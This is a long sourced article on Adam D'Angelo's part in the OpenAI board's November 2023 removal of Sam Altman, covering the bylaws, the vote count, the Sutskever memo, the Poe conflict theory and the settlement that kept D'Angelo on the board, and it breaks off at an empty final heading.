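# Adam D'Angelo and the Vote to Remove Sam Altman from OpenAI in November 2023

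## OpenAI's board and Adam D'Angelo's seat on it

On 17 November 2023, four of the six board members of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Altman returned within five days under a new board, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep a seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley have each since explained the decision in print or under oath. D'Angelo has said little about it, so what is known of his part comes from documents, other people's accounts and his own few remarks.

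### A charity in charge of a company

The board that dismissed Altman governed a charity, OpenAI, Inc., which is a 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt organisation with charitable purposes under American tax law. In announcing the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described OpenAI, Inc. as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". All commercial operations, including ChatGPT, sat below the charity.

OpenAI's founders chose a non-profit in 2015 after considering two other models, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, an essay published three days after the firing. They saw no feasible way to start a government project, and they rejected an ordinary venture-backed startup because they did not want the superintelligence they hoped to build concentrated in the hands of a single for-profit company. They set out to raise $1 billion for the non-profit, but four years later they had learned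 that even $1 billion does not go far in training large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

In 2019, therefore, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm beneath the charity, with Altman running it. Fortune (2023) reported that this arm went on to raise $13 billion from Microsoft. It was a "capped-profit" company, which limited what investors could earn, and OpenAI had warned them that it had no obligation to make a profit.

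OpenAI's investors had no vote on who ran it. Fortune (2023), using a map of the corporate structure from late 2022, described a charity with full governance rights over a holding company owned by employees and minority investors, including Microsoft and several venture capital firms. A backer of Microsoft's size would normally ask for a board seat and get one, according to BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, but the non-profit board had no need to offer it. Microsoft did not seem to mind. A week before the firing, its president, Brad Smith, asked an audience in Paris whether they would trust technology more from a non-profit or from a company "entirely controlled by one human being", a dig at Mark Zuckerberg's Meta, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*.

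Corporate directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act in the interest of others. In an ordinary company, they owe these duties, roughly speaking, to the shareholders, but OpenAI, Inc. had no shareholders. Its certificate of incorporation, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) at California's charity registry, allows no capital stock, irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to its charitable purposes, and bars any director or officer from taking a share of its income.

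OpenAI's Charter, a later statement of principles, is more sweeping. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) quoted its declaration that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and asked what loyalty could mean for a director in that position. The firm began from the premise that an OpenAI director was still the director of a non-profit corporation, with the usual duties, and that the duty of loyalty typically requires a board free of conflicts of interest. Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*, wrote that the directors' duty was to pursue safe and broadly beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI, software that can reason as people do), whatever the effect on shareholders of the non-profit's subsidiary.

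Since humanity cannot sue, it falls to state attorneys general to hold a charity's directors to its mission. The campaign Not For Private Gain therefore addressed its later objections to OpenAI's restructuring to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On the campaign's account, the charity's full management control over the operating company mattered because it gave the directors the authority to carry out their duty. That authority included the power to stop OpenAI's work on AGI. Less than two months before the firing, the Platformer essayist asked Toner on stage whether she would really use that power, and she demurred.

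The board cited this duty when it removed Altman. Its 17 November statement is best known for the charge that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but in a passage quoted by Maginative, the board also said that despite the company's "dramatic growth", it remained responsible for advancing the mission and preserving the principles of the Charter. In practice, directors needed candour from OpenAI's officers to carry out this duty, because the bylaws let them rely in good faith on what officers reported, and directors who did not work at the company had few other ways of knowing what went on there.

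Investors did have informal leverage. According to Fortune (2023), they could apply public or private pressure and withdraw future funding where contracts allowed it, and Microsoft also supplied the computing power on which OpenAI's technology runs. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine argued, in Fortune's paraphrase, that the $13 billion had given Microsoft implicit control. Perhaps it had, but Microsoft could only put pressure on the board afterwards, and the directors needed nobody's permission to act on 17 November. Lichtenberg and Ivanova pointed out that Altman, unusually for a technology founder, held no equity in OpenAI and so lacked the kind of control that Zuckerberg has over Meta.

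### What the bylaws required

The bylaws of January 2016, which OpenAI filed with the same registration form, confirm the usual account that a majority of the directors could remove any director without warning. On 17 November, Altman lost both his seat on the board and his job as chief executive, and the bylaws have a different procedure for removal from each.

Under OpenAI's bylaws, the serving directors are also the corporation's "members". They alone elect and remove directors, as shareholders would in a company. They can remove a director at any time, with or without cause, and without a meeting or prior notice. Written consent is enough, on paper or electronically, if as many members sign as would be needed to carry the vote with every member present, which means four signatures on a board of six.

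The board had to act collectively to remove the chief executive. Officers serve "at the pleasure of the Board", which can dismiss them without cause, subject to any rights in their employment contracts. The board can decide this at a meeting if every director has had at least forty-eight hours' notice by telephone or electronic message, or four days' notice by post. A majority of the directors in office makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. The board can also decide without a meeting if every director consents in writing.

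Notice of a meeting would have tipped off Altman and Greg Brockman, the board's chair, and a unanimous written consent would have needed both their signatures. The other four directors could have avoided both problems by first signing, as members, a consent that removed Altman and Brockman from the board. The removal would have taken effect at once, leaving the four as the whole board. They could then have dismissed Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent, without notice to anyone. This is a reading of the 2016 text, not a record of the legal advice the directors had, but it explains how they could act both lawfully and in secret.

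Many accounts, including Fan and Nguyen's in a Harvard law journal, note that Brockman was not part of the meeting about Altman. Fortune reported that Brockman said he did not know it was going to happen. If the board formally decided to dismiss Altman on the video call where he heard the news, then the failure to notify Brockman was a defect under the 2016 rules. If the four had already signed, they used the call only to tell Altman.

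The 2016 bylaws were probably not the version in force in 2023. They cap the board at seven, and early in 2023 it had nine directors, so the members had presumably amended them at least once. They also provide for members, although under the certificate OpenAI had filed four weeks earlier, the corporation was to have none. Later evidence agrees with the bylaws on the main point. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a newsletter item, summarises an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who appeared for Elon Musk as an expert witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to that analysis, a simple majority of the non-profit board could dismiss the chief executive until October 2025. Since then, dismissal has required two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors.

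### From nine directors to six

Three people left the board in 2023: Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a director at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former congressman from Texas. Platformer dates Hoffman's departure to March. The BBC noted that departing directors had often cited conflicts of interest over the years. The three seats were still empty in November, which left what the BBC called an unusually small board for a company reportedly worth $80 billion.

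Three of the remaining six directors worked for OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, who was president as well as chair. The independent directors were D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. McCauley held an adjunct post at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Fortune reported that no director could hold a financial interest in OpenAI, but other accounts say only a majority of the board had to be free of any stake.

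After the departures, the independent directors could no longer remove anyone by themselves. On the nine-member board, a majority was five, and six directors did not work for OpenAI. On the six-member board, a majority was four, and only three directors were independent, so they needed the vote of at least one of the three employees, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The employees likewise could not remove an independent director without the vote of one of the other two. One director changing sides could now decide who controlled OpenAI, which had not been true in January.

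Platformer argued that the board's balance had also shifted from corporate interests toward public-benefit ones. Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each philanthropic dollar and that was early to fund research into the long-term consequences of AI. Platformer did not link D'Angelo to the movement. After Hoffman left, D'Angelo was the only independent director who ran a well-known technology company, which makes the firing hard to explain as purely the work of effective altruists.

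### D'Angelo before the firing

D'Angelo was thirty-nine in November 2023 and had spent most of his career at consumer internet companies. He and Zuckerberg had helped make Synapse, a music player that suggested songs, when they were students at Phillips Exeter Academy, a boarding school in New Hampshire. D'Angelo graduated from the California Institute of Technology, became chief technology officer of Facebook, and then co-founded Quora, a question-and-answer site where he is still chief executive.

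His interest in AI is older than any of these companies. In a conversation that the venture capital firm a16z published after the firing, he recalled trying to build AI products in college and finding that the technology "just wasn't there". Social networking was starting to boom at the same time. D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board in 2018, when OpenAI was solely a research charity. It created its for-profit arm a year later, and he stayed on the board as it became the parent of a large business. He discussed that period in a May 2025 podcast, South Park Commons' *The Origin Story of Facebook, Quora & OpenAI*, whose description mentions his "early conviction in OpenAI".

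By 2023 he was also in the AI business. Early that year Quora publicly released Poe, a service that gives users access to chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI. Some critics of the firing later called Poe a conflict of interest. Poe is based on the idea that people will want many models, not just one. D'Angelo and George (2024) discussed the service four months after the firing in *Bringing AI to the Masses*, which includes a section headed "The future of AI is multi-model and multimodal".

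The 2016 bylaws did not forbid directors from having outside business of this kind. A contract between OpenAI and an organisation that one of its directors helped to run could stand if the board knew the material facts and a majority of the disinterested directors approved it in good faith, or if the contract was fair to OpenAI when the board authorised it. Because that rule is about contracts, it does not settle whether a director with such an interest should vote on the chief executive.

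D'Angelo's clearest public statement about OpenAI's purpose before the firing came in an interview with Forbes in January 2023, the month Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. He said there was "no outcome where this organization is one of the big five technology companies". He described OpenAI as fundamentally different and said he hoped it could do much more good for the world than it would by becoming another corporation of that size.

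D'Angelo's remark is close to what the certificate and the Charter required of him, and he volunteered it when OpenAI was starting to look like a future technology giant. It is hard to infer more from it, because he was talking about what OpenAI should become and did not complain about how Altman was running it. Altman had helped design the structure D'Angelo was praising and could have said the same thing.

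## How four directors came to vote for Altman's removal

### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and AI companies can make their promises believable. It described the safety practices of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, more favorably than OpenAI's. The following May, Fortune (2024) reported Toner's account that the paper enraged Altman and that he "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board.

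Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal later described one such lie. By her account, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, but McCauley had said no such thing. Sutskever confirmed part of this under oath on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says that he discussed Toner's removal with Altman and "at least at one point" supported it. He did not remember the specifics, so his answer does not settle what Altman told him about McCauley.

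Sutskever, who voted to remove Altman, also thought Altman's objection to the paper had some merit. He called the paper "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, although he recalled only that it praised Anthropic. Toner objected to how Altman went after her. She also said, in the May 2024 interview, that this happened in late October, when the directors were already talking seriously about dismissing him. If so, the quarrel hardened a discussion already under way.

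### The Sutskever memo

Toner testified that the discussion began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, though he would not call this planning because it had not been feasible. He was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which came about through board departures in 2023. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, also took her doubts to directors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt about the firing.

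Sutskever testified that the independent directors had asked him to write a memo. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked which of them, Sutskever replied, "It was most likely Adam D'Angelo." He didn't remember the date or the exact words, only that D'Angelo had asked something like whether he had screenshots. But a moment later he said that either D'Angelo or all three independent directors together had asked him to collect the screenshots.

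Sutskever was recalling this two years later and was not certain of it. If his memory is right, D'Angelo had already heard the accusations when he asked for screenshots, because Sutskever had voiced them to the independent directors before writing anything down. D'Angelo may have asked because he doubted the accusations, or because he believed them and expected to have to defend acting on them, but Sutskever's testimony does not establish which.

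The Sutskever memo ran to 52 pages. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. The examples behind this were mostly stories from inside the management team:

- Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever counted this as lying.
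- Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions.
- Altman had set Amodei's sister Daniela against Murati, and had subtly retaliated when Murati gave him critical feedback.

Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots and much of the story they illustrated. Sutskever said he "fully believed" what she told him. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document from September 2022 in which Murati had already listed her objections to Altman's management, including "constant panic around our projects". She apparently shared them with him directly. But Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related", which is much milder than Sutskever's first page.

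Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. He used disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the board a similarly critical memo about Brockman.

### GPT-4 Turbo as a test of the evidence

One section of the memo concerned GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel that reviewed models before release. GPT-4 Turbo was an updated version of GPT-4 that OpenAI unveiled on 6 November 2023.

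Murati gave her version in a video deposition that the court watched in May 2026. Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department, then under Jason Kwon, considered a review by the panel unnecessary, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked and found that Kwon was telling her something different, which she described as a "misalignment" between the two men. Sutskever had used a blunter heading, "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", and every screenshot beneath it came from Murati.

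Sutskever never spoke to Kwon. Questioned by Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, he said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported a review, but realised "in hindsight" that he had not. According to AI Directory, Murati testified that she made sure the panel reviewed the model anyway. Musk's lawyers nonetheless presented the episode to the jury as a release without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reported that Molo asked Schizer, the Columbia law professor, to assume that there had been no review and that Altman had falsely told others none was required. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

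If Murati is right, half of Molo's premise is wrong. The other half is still serious, because an executive who misreports legal advice about a safety check can cause the company to skip the check. But Altman allegedly misled Murati, and the board dismissed him for a lack of candour with the board. For the allegation to support that charge, the directors had to infer that he treated them as he treated her. The independent directors had some reason to think so if Altman had just misrepresented McCauley to Sutskever.

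### What Sutskever conceded

Other parts of the memo rested on weaker evidence than the GPT-4 Turbo story. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman once led, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever did not check the claim with Lightcap, and he did not ask Brockman about Murati's similar claim about Brockman's departure from the payments company Stripe.

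Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to certain colleagues, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone did, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about it. He had not approached Diane Yoon himself, though she had been at meetings between Murati and Altman. "It didn't occur to me," he said. If D'Angelo asked for the screenshots, he may also have checked them against what other people remembered. That would be the most informative thing to know about his part, but Sutskever could not say whether he did.

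Sutskever now thinks that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". Murati, the memo's main source, was harsher, testifying that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to Robertson and colleagues.

Sutskever did not retract the memo. He testified that when he wrote it, he thought the appropriate action was "termination", and that he had since learned no facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo matter. He turned against the dismissal within days, but Fortune (2026) reported that at the trial he explained this as an attempt to keep the company from being destroyed. When he gave his deposition, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed it was probably paying his legal fees, neither of which gave him an obvious reason to exaggerate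 the case against its chief executive.

Sutskever may have had a personal reason in 2023. Two days after the firing, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed colleagues an explanation, which *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) published from the court record. In the full text, available in *Why Sam Altman was fired*, Scott attributed two grievances to Sutskever. One was that computing power went to products such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI's researchers resented. The other was that Altman had promoted Pachocki, who used to work for Sutskever and was now making the breakthroughs Sutskever had been seeking. Scott was firmly on Altman's side and was passing on his "best understanding" of events, but both his account and the memo describe a conflict over Pachocki's role. Altman could have been right to promote Pachocki and still have told the two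 researchers different things about it.

Scott thought the other directors had been susceptible to Sutskever's pitch because two of them were effective altruists and none had enough experience of "running things". That description doesn't fit D'Angelo well, since he had been Facebook's chief technology officer and had run Quora for well over a decade. Scott also made a narrower and more plausible complaint, that nobody on the board knew how to replace a chief executive or sought help from someone who did.

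The independent directors relied on more than the memo. Field reported Toner's testimony that the concerns Murati and Sutskever raised had materially advanced the board's own, which implies that the directors already had some. Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause", so an error in any one of Sutskever's stories would do less to undermine the decision. But this helps less than it might seem to, because the evidence in Sutskever's 52 pages came largely from Murati, who also spoke to directors herself.

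### Four votes out of six

On 16 November D'Angelo, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field. D'Angelo's signature is the firmest evidence of his part in these weeks. By Scott's timeline, the four told Murati late that night. They had therefore decided before the video call at about noon the next day, which Altman joined from a hotel in Las Vegas. He expected only Sutskever but found the three independent directors there as well, The Japan Times (2023) reported.

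Removing Altman required four of the board's six votes, so he would have stayed if any one of the four directors had refused. In this sense D'Angelo's vote was decisive, as were the other three.

Toner's seat mattered so much in October because of the same arithmetic. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever needed a fourth vote, from D'Angelo or McCauley, to remove her. If Sutskever believed that McCauley wanted Toner gone, he would have thought they had four votes. Altman may have had something less formal in mind, such as persuading Toner to resign, but a false report of McCauley's opinion would have helped with that too.

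With Toner gone, the board would have had five members and a majority of three. Sutskever would have held the deciding vote between Altman and Brockman on one side and the independent directors, D'Angelo and McCauley, on the other. He could still have joined the independent directors to dismiss Altman, or joined Altman and Brockman to elect a new director, which three votes could not do on a board of six.

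On 22 November 2023, the pseudonymous writer Gwern centred his explanation on the second possibility, in a passage that Willison (2023) quoted. Gwern argued that expelling Toner would have given Altman "a temporary majority with which to appoint a replacement director", and that Altman could then have made further replacements until he permanently controlled the only body that oversaw him. Gwern thought the directors all understood this and had therefore failed for months to agree on anyone to fill the empty seats.

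Gwern's argument assumes that Sutskever would have voted with Altman. Sutskever's later testimony makes that doubtful, since he had privately wanted Altman out for a long time, though Altman did not know it. A single appointment could also have protected Altman. With a loyal sixth director, he and Brockman would have had three votes, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Sutskever could no longer have reached four. Sutskever attributed the rush to inexperience. The directors also had a reason to hurry, because they had exactly enough votes and could lose their majority through a single resignation, appointment or change of mind.

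### The theory that D'Angelo was protecting Poe

The theory that D'Angelo voted to protect Poe depends on what OpenAI announced at its first developer conference on 6 November. The company let users build custom versions of ChatGPT without programming, and said it would open a store where the makers of popular ones would earn money. Quora had announced a very similar plan for Poe that autumn. It would pay people who created bots by writing prompts, as well as developers who connected their own bots, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Is Working on New Frontier Model to Succeed GPT-4*. D'Angelo signed the document dismissing Altman ten days after the conference.

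D'Angelo cared about Poe. A journalist who met him at an AI conference earlier that year called it his "pet project" in *OpenAI's board needs to say something* (2023). The journalist Kara Swisher also reported that the launch had played a part in the firing. In a post that Tsai (2023) collected on the day, she wrote that the developer conference and "how the store was introduced" had been a turning point at which Altman pushed "too far, too fast". But her sources put Sutskever at the centre of the story, along with his tensions with Altman and Brockman over role and influence, and she did not mention Poe in that post.

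The main difficulty for the theory is timing. If the directors were seriously discussing Altman's dismissal in late October, as Toner said, the launch of OpenAI's custom chatbots on 6 November cannot have started the process. It could still have swayed D'Angelo if he was undecided until then. Sutskever could not remember when D'Angelo asked for screenshots, but a request before 6 November would show that D'Angelo was already examining the case against Altman before the launch.

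It is also unclear what D'Angelo stood to gain. The custom chatbots had already launched, and nothing suggests that Murati, the technology chief whom the four directors chose to replace Altman, would have withdrawn them. Poe, which D'Angelo had described to Semafor in April 2023 as a kind of web browser for AI, needed OpenAI, its best-known supplier, so a crisis there was a risk to the business. According to Best of AI's summary of a later TechCrunch interview, he said he saw more potential for collaboration with OpenAI than for competition, and that Quora was still a "big customer". He could be expected to say this whatever his motives had been, but Quora did depend on OpenAI commercially.

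Three people with no stake in Poe reached the same decision as D'Angelo. Toner has said that "all four of us who fired him" concluded that they could not believe what Altman told them. That includes D'Angelo, who has not confirmed it. If she is right, he had a sufficient reason to vote for removal that had nothing to do with Quora. Scott harshly criticized the directors and their motives in a private email, but he did not mention Poe.

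Altman rejected the accusation. At the end of November 2023, after returning as chief executive, Altman (2023) wrote publicly that D'Angelo "has always been very clear with me and the Board" about the potential conflict. He wrote that D'Angelo had recused himself "when appropriate" and had offered to leave the board if the others ever thought it necessary. Altman also said that Quora was a large customer and that having a customer on the board had been helpful.

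Altman's defence of D'Angelo is good evidence that D'Angelo had disclosed the conflict and that Altman had accepted the arrangement. D'Angelo had voted to dismiss him two weeks earlier, and Altman could have let the suspicion stand. Other directors could also have contradicted his claims about D'Angelo's recusal and offer to resign. Altman did have a motive to make peace, since D'Angelo was still one of the directors he answered to, and he thanked Toner and McCauley in the same thread.

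Altman did not say when D'Angelo had stepped aside, or whether he had done so over OpenAI's plans for custom chatbots. D'Angelo did not step aside from the decision to dismiss Altman. Without his signature, the other three directors could not have reached the four they needed, and Altman would have kept his job.

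## The public statement, the missing explanation and Altman's return

### What the 17 November statement alleged

D'Angelo and the other three directors gave their public case against Altman in one sentence of the statement OpenAI published on 17 November. They concluded that he was not "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". They added that they no longer had confidence in him. The rest of the statement covered the succession, OpenAI's structure and its mission.

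The charge concerns only what Altman told the directors, not what he told customers, investors or the public. An executive can also fail to be candid by leaving things out, so a director could sign the statement without believing that Altman had told an outright lie. The independent directors chose this milder wording even though they already had the Sutskever memo, which accused him of lying.

The directors gave no example, date or subject. They attributed their conclusion to "a deliberative review process by the board" but did not describe the process or say whether Altman had had a chance to answer. D'Angelo appears only in the list of directors, as an independent director and Quora's chief executive. The directors noted that the independent members held no equity in OpenAI, but they did not mention Poe.

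The directors seem to have expected a quiet handover. They thanked Altman, predicted a "seamless transition" under Murati, and announced that Brockman would step down as board chair but keep his job and report to the chief executive. Brockman and Pachocki resigned that night, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reconstructed the weekend from court filings.

Since the directors had not said what Altman was less than candid about, outsiders guessed. By Monday, Fortune (2023) was suggesting that the trigger might have been Altman's secretive plan for an AI-chip venture or a dispute over safety in which he wanted to move faster than Sutskever. The safety theory appealed to people because it fitted what they already knew about OpenAI's charter and about Toner's and McCauley's ties to effective altruism. But Emmett Shear, the Twitch co-founder whom the directors had just made interim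 chief executive, wrote that they "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that he would not have taken the job without their support for commercializing OpenAI's models.

Shear had not taken part in the decision, and he was trying to calm a company whose staff were threatening to leave. He also denied only a "specific disagreement", which does not rule out the GPT-4 Turbo episode as a factor. The complaint there was that Altman had misreported legal advice about a safety review. Still, Shear's denial agrees with what the law firm WilmerHale concluded after months of interviews. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, went further and blamed Altman's allies and people hostile to concern about AI risk for spreading a false narrative about the firing that exploited effective altruism's bad press.

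### Five days without an explanation

The directors gave almost nobody time to prepare. Murati had less than a day's notice. GeekWire reported that she called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, only 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. Scott wrote that she "sounded like she had been run over by a truck".

Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, then ruled out "malfeasance", the most alarming reading of the announcement, in an internal memo, but he gave no other explanation. Sutskever reportedly gave staff two examples of what Altman had done. He had assigned the same project to two people, and he had given two directors different opinions of the same employee. The first example resembles the conflict over Pachocki's role described in the Sutskever memo. Without the surrounding history, though, both sound like ordinary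 bad management, and it is easy to see why employees did not think they justified losing a chief executive.

According to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*, Nadella testified in May 2026 that he, too, never got a specific explanation beyond the phrase in the public statement, and he called the directors' handling of the firing "amateur city". Courthouse News reported that he had discussed the firing with board members, could not get clear answers on specifics, and came away thinking there might have been some "jealousies". Neither outlet named the directors he spoke to. D'Angelo may well have been among them, since he was the one who ran a technology company, but these reports don't establish what, if anything, he told Nadella.

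The directors stayed silent partly because they felt they could not reveal that Murati had supplied some of the most detailed evidence against Altman, according to a passage from Keach Hagey's book that Reece (2025) posted. They had counted on her to calm employees while they looked for a permanent chief executive. Instead, Hagey wrote, she was "leading her colleagues in a revolt against the board".

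That put the directors in a bad position. If they published the screenshots, colleagues would probably work out that the interim chief executive was a source against the man her staff wanted back. If they published nothing, she could join the demand for an explanation, even though that explanation rested largely on her own material. They could have avoided some of this by choosing someone else to run the company, or by agreeing with her beforehand on what she would tell people.

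Protecting Murati cannot explain all of the silence, because the directors also had complaints that did not depend on her. GeekWire reported from Toner's and McCauley's depositions that they learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. Altman called the release a "research preview" of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but he acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about it. The directors could have made this complaint public without exposing any employee.

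The directors reportedly cited legal advice as well. Lawyers often tell boards to say little about a dismissal, because a specific accusation can lead to a claim for defamation or breach of contract. That would explain the terse press release better than the silence towards Nadella, because the directors could have spoken to him in confidence.

There is a strong case that the directors' decision was reversed because they stayed silent. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about Altman's removal. The directors seem to have made no plan to persuade employees, and Altman's supporters went largely unanswered over the weekend. Scott described a "whole horde" of employees contacting Altman and Brockman and promising to resign.

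A fuller explanation might not have persuaded employees to support the board. They had a financial reason to want Altman back, since the firing endangered a sale of shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and many were loyal to him. But the directors had given them little reason to side with the board by the time they had to choose.

### D'Angelo and the negotiations

Talks about Altman's return began almost immediately. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman to ask whether he was free, and Altman replied that he was on a board call. Altman later testified that he came back at the board's invitation, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

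Fortune (2023) reported that by Sunday the directors had agreed in principle to step down but were refusing to do so formally, and were vetting possible successors. Altman wanted existing directors removed as part of any deal. Nadella was leading the talks between the sides. According to press accounts that day, Murati was planning to rehire Altman and Brockman and was discussing this with D'Angelo. These discussions are the clearest sign that D'Angelo played an individual role that weekend, but they do not show that he agreed with her.

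That night the directors appointed Shear instead, replacing Murati after about two days. If all four took part, the appointment needed three votes under the 2016 bylaws. D'Angelo probably voted for it, because without him Toner and McCauley would have needed Sutskever, who announced the next morning that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. This inference from the vote count suggests that D'Angelo still opposed simply handing the company back to Altman on Sunday.

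The directors also considered a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. The directors then held a call with a group that included Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever did not know what the obstacles were. The talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began.

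Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger and recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive". Asked whether all of them were, he replied that "at the very least, none were unsupportive". He remembered Toner as the most supportive but could not say for certain whether anyone had advocated the merger. His testimony therefore indicates only that D'Angelo did not object. Because Sutskever disliked the idea so much, he may have mistaken a willingness to listen for support.

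In a meeting after the firing, OpenAI's executives warned the board that without Altman the company would be destroyed, which would be inconsistent with its mission. A merger would at least have addressed that concern. Sutskever recalled Toner replying to the executives that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had said it even more directly than that. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but for him the answer that week was "definitely" no. Sutskever was not asked what D'Angelo thought.

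On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors resigned. Sutskever changed sides and signed it too, but D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley now made up a majority of the four remaining directors. Under the 2016 bylaws, electing new directors by written consent would have required three of the four to sign, so Altman needed at least two of these three independent directors to accept a settlement.

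The independent directors could not keep the staff. Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary for Altman's team by Saturday evening, and on Sunday night Nadella announced that he was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. Nadella testified that this was "definitely not my preferred thing", but it meant that employees could leave together and lose little. If the independent directors had refused every offer, they could have ended up governing a company with almost no employees.

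### Why D'Angelo stayed

On Tuesday, 21 November, Altman discussed possible directors by text with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. He first described a five-member board. Nadella objected to two candidates, the former Google Cloud chief Diane Greene and the venture capitalist Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Altman then proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle the investigation into the firing.

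Smith worried that Summers was "so mercurial" and warned Altman, "Your future would be decided by Larry". Altman replied that he would accept it after his conversations with Summers. "it's bullshit but i want to save this," he wrote, and asked whether the others could live with it. GeekWire reported no objection to D'Angelo in the exchange, although he had voted to dismiss Altman five days earlier.

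Musk's lawyers argue that these texts show how much influence Microsoft had over a charity whose board it had no seat on. Nadella answered that Altman had started the discussion and that OpenAI's board was free to ignore Microsoft's suggestions. He was formally right, but Altman was vetting names with Microsoft before agreeing to them. No comparable record shows how D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley chose theirs.

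The settlement made D'Angelo "the only returning member of OpenAI's former board", as Fortune (2023) put it. Altman gave no reason for this in the message to staff that OpenAI published when he formally returned at the end of November. He thanked D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley for working with him on the solution and said he was excited to keep working with D'Angelo.

The most likely explanation is that D'Angelo was the one director both sides could accept. Altman had tried to get Toner off the board in October, and she had since told his executives that destroying the company could serve its mission. D'Angelo had no such public quarrel with him and knew how to run a technology company. For the outgoing directors, keeping him meant that someone who had seen the evidence would still be on the board when Taylor and Summers decided what to do about Altman.

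Altman's text shows only that he was willing to have D'Angelo on the board at the end of the negotiations, not that D'Angelo's seat was a reward for changing sides. Altman accepted Summers in the same proposal while calling some part of the arrangement "bullshit", and he gave up his own seat. These are signs of a compromise, and the outgoing directors may have insisted on D'Angelo as part of it.

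### The WilmerHale review

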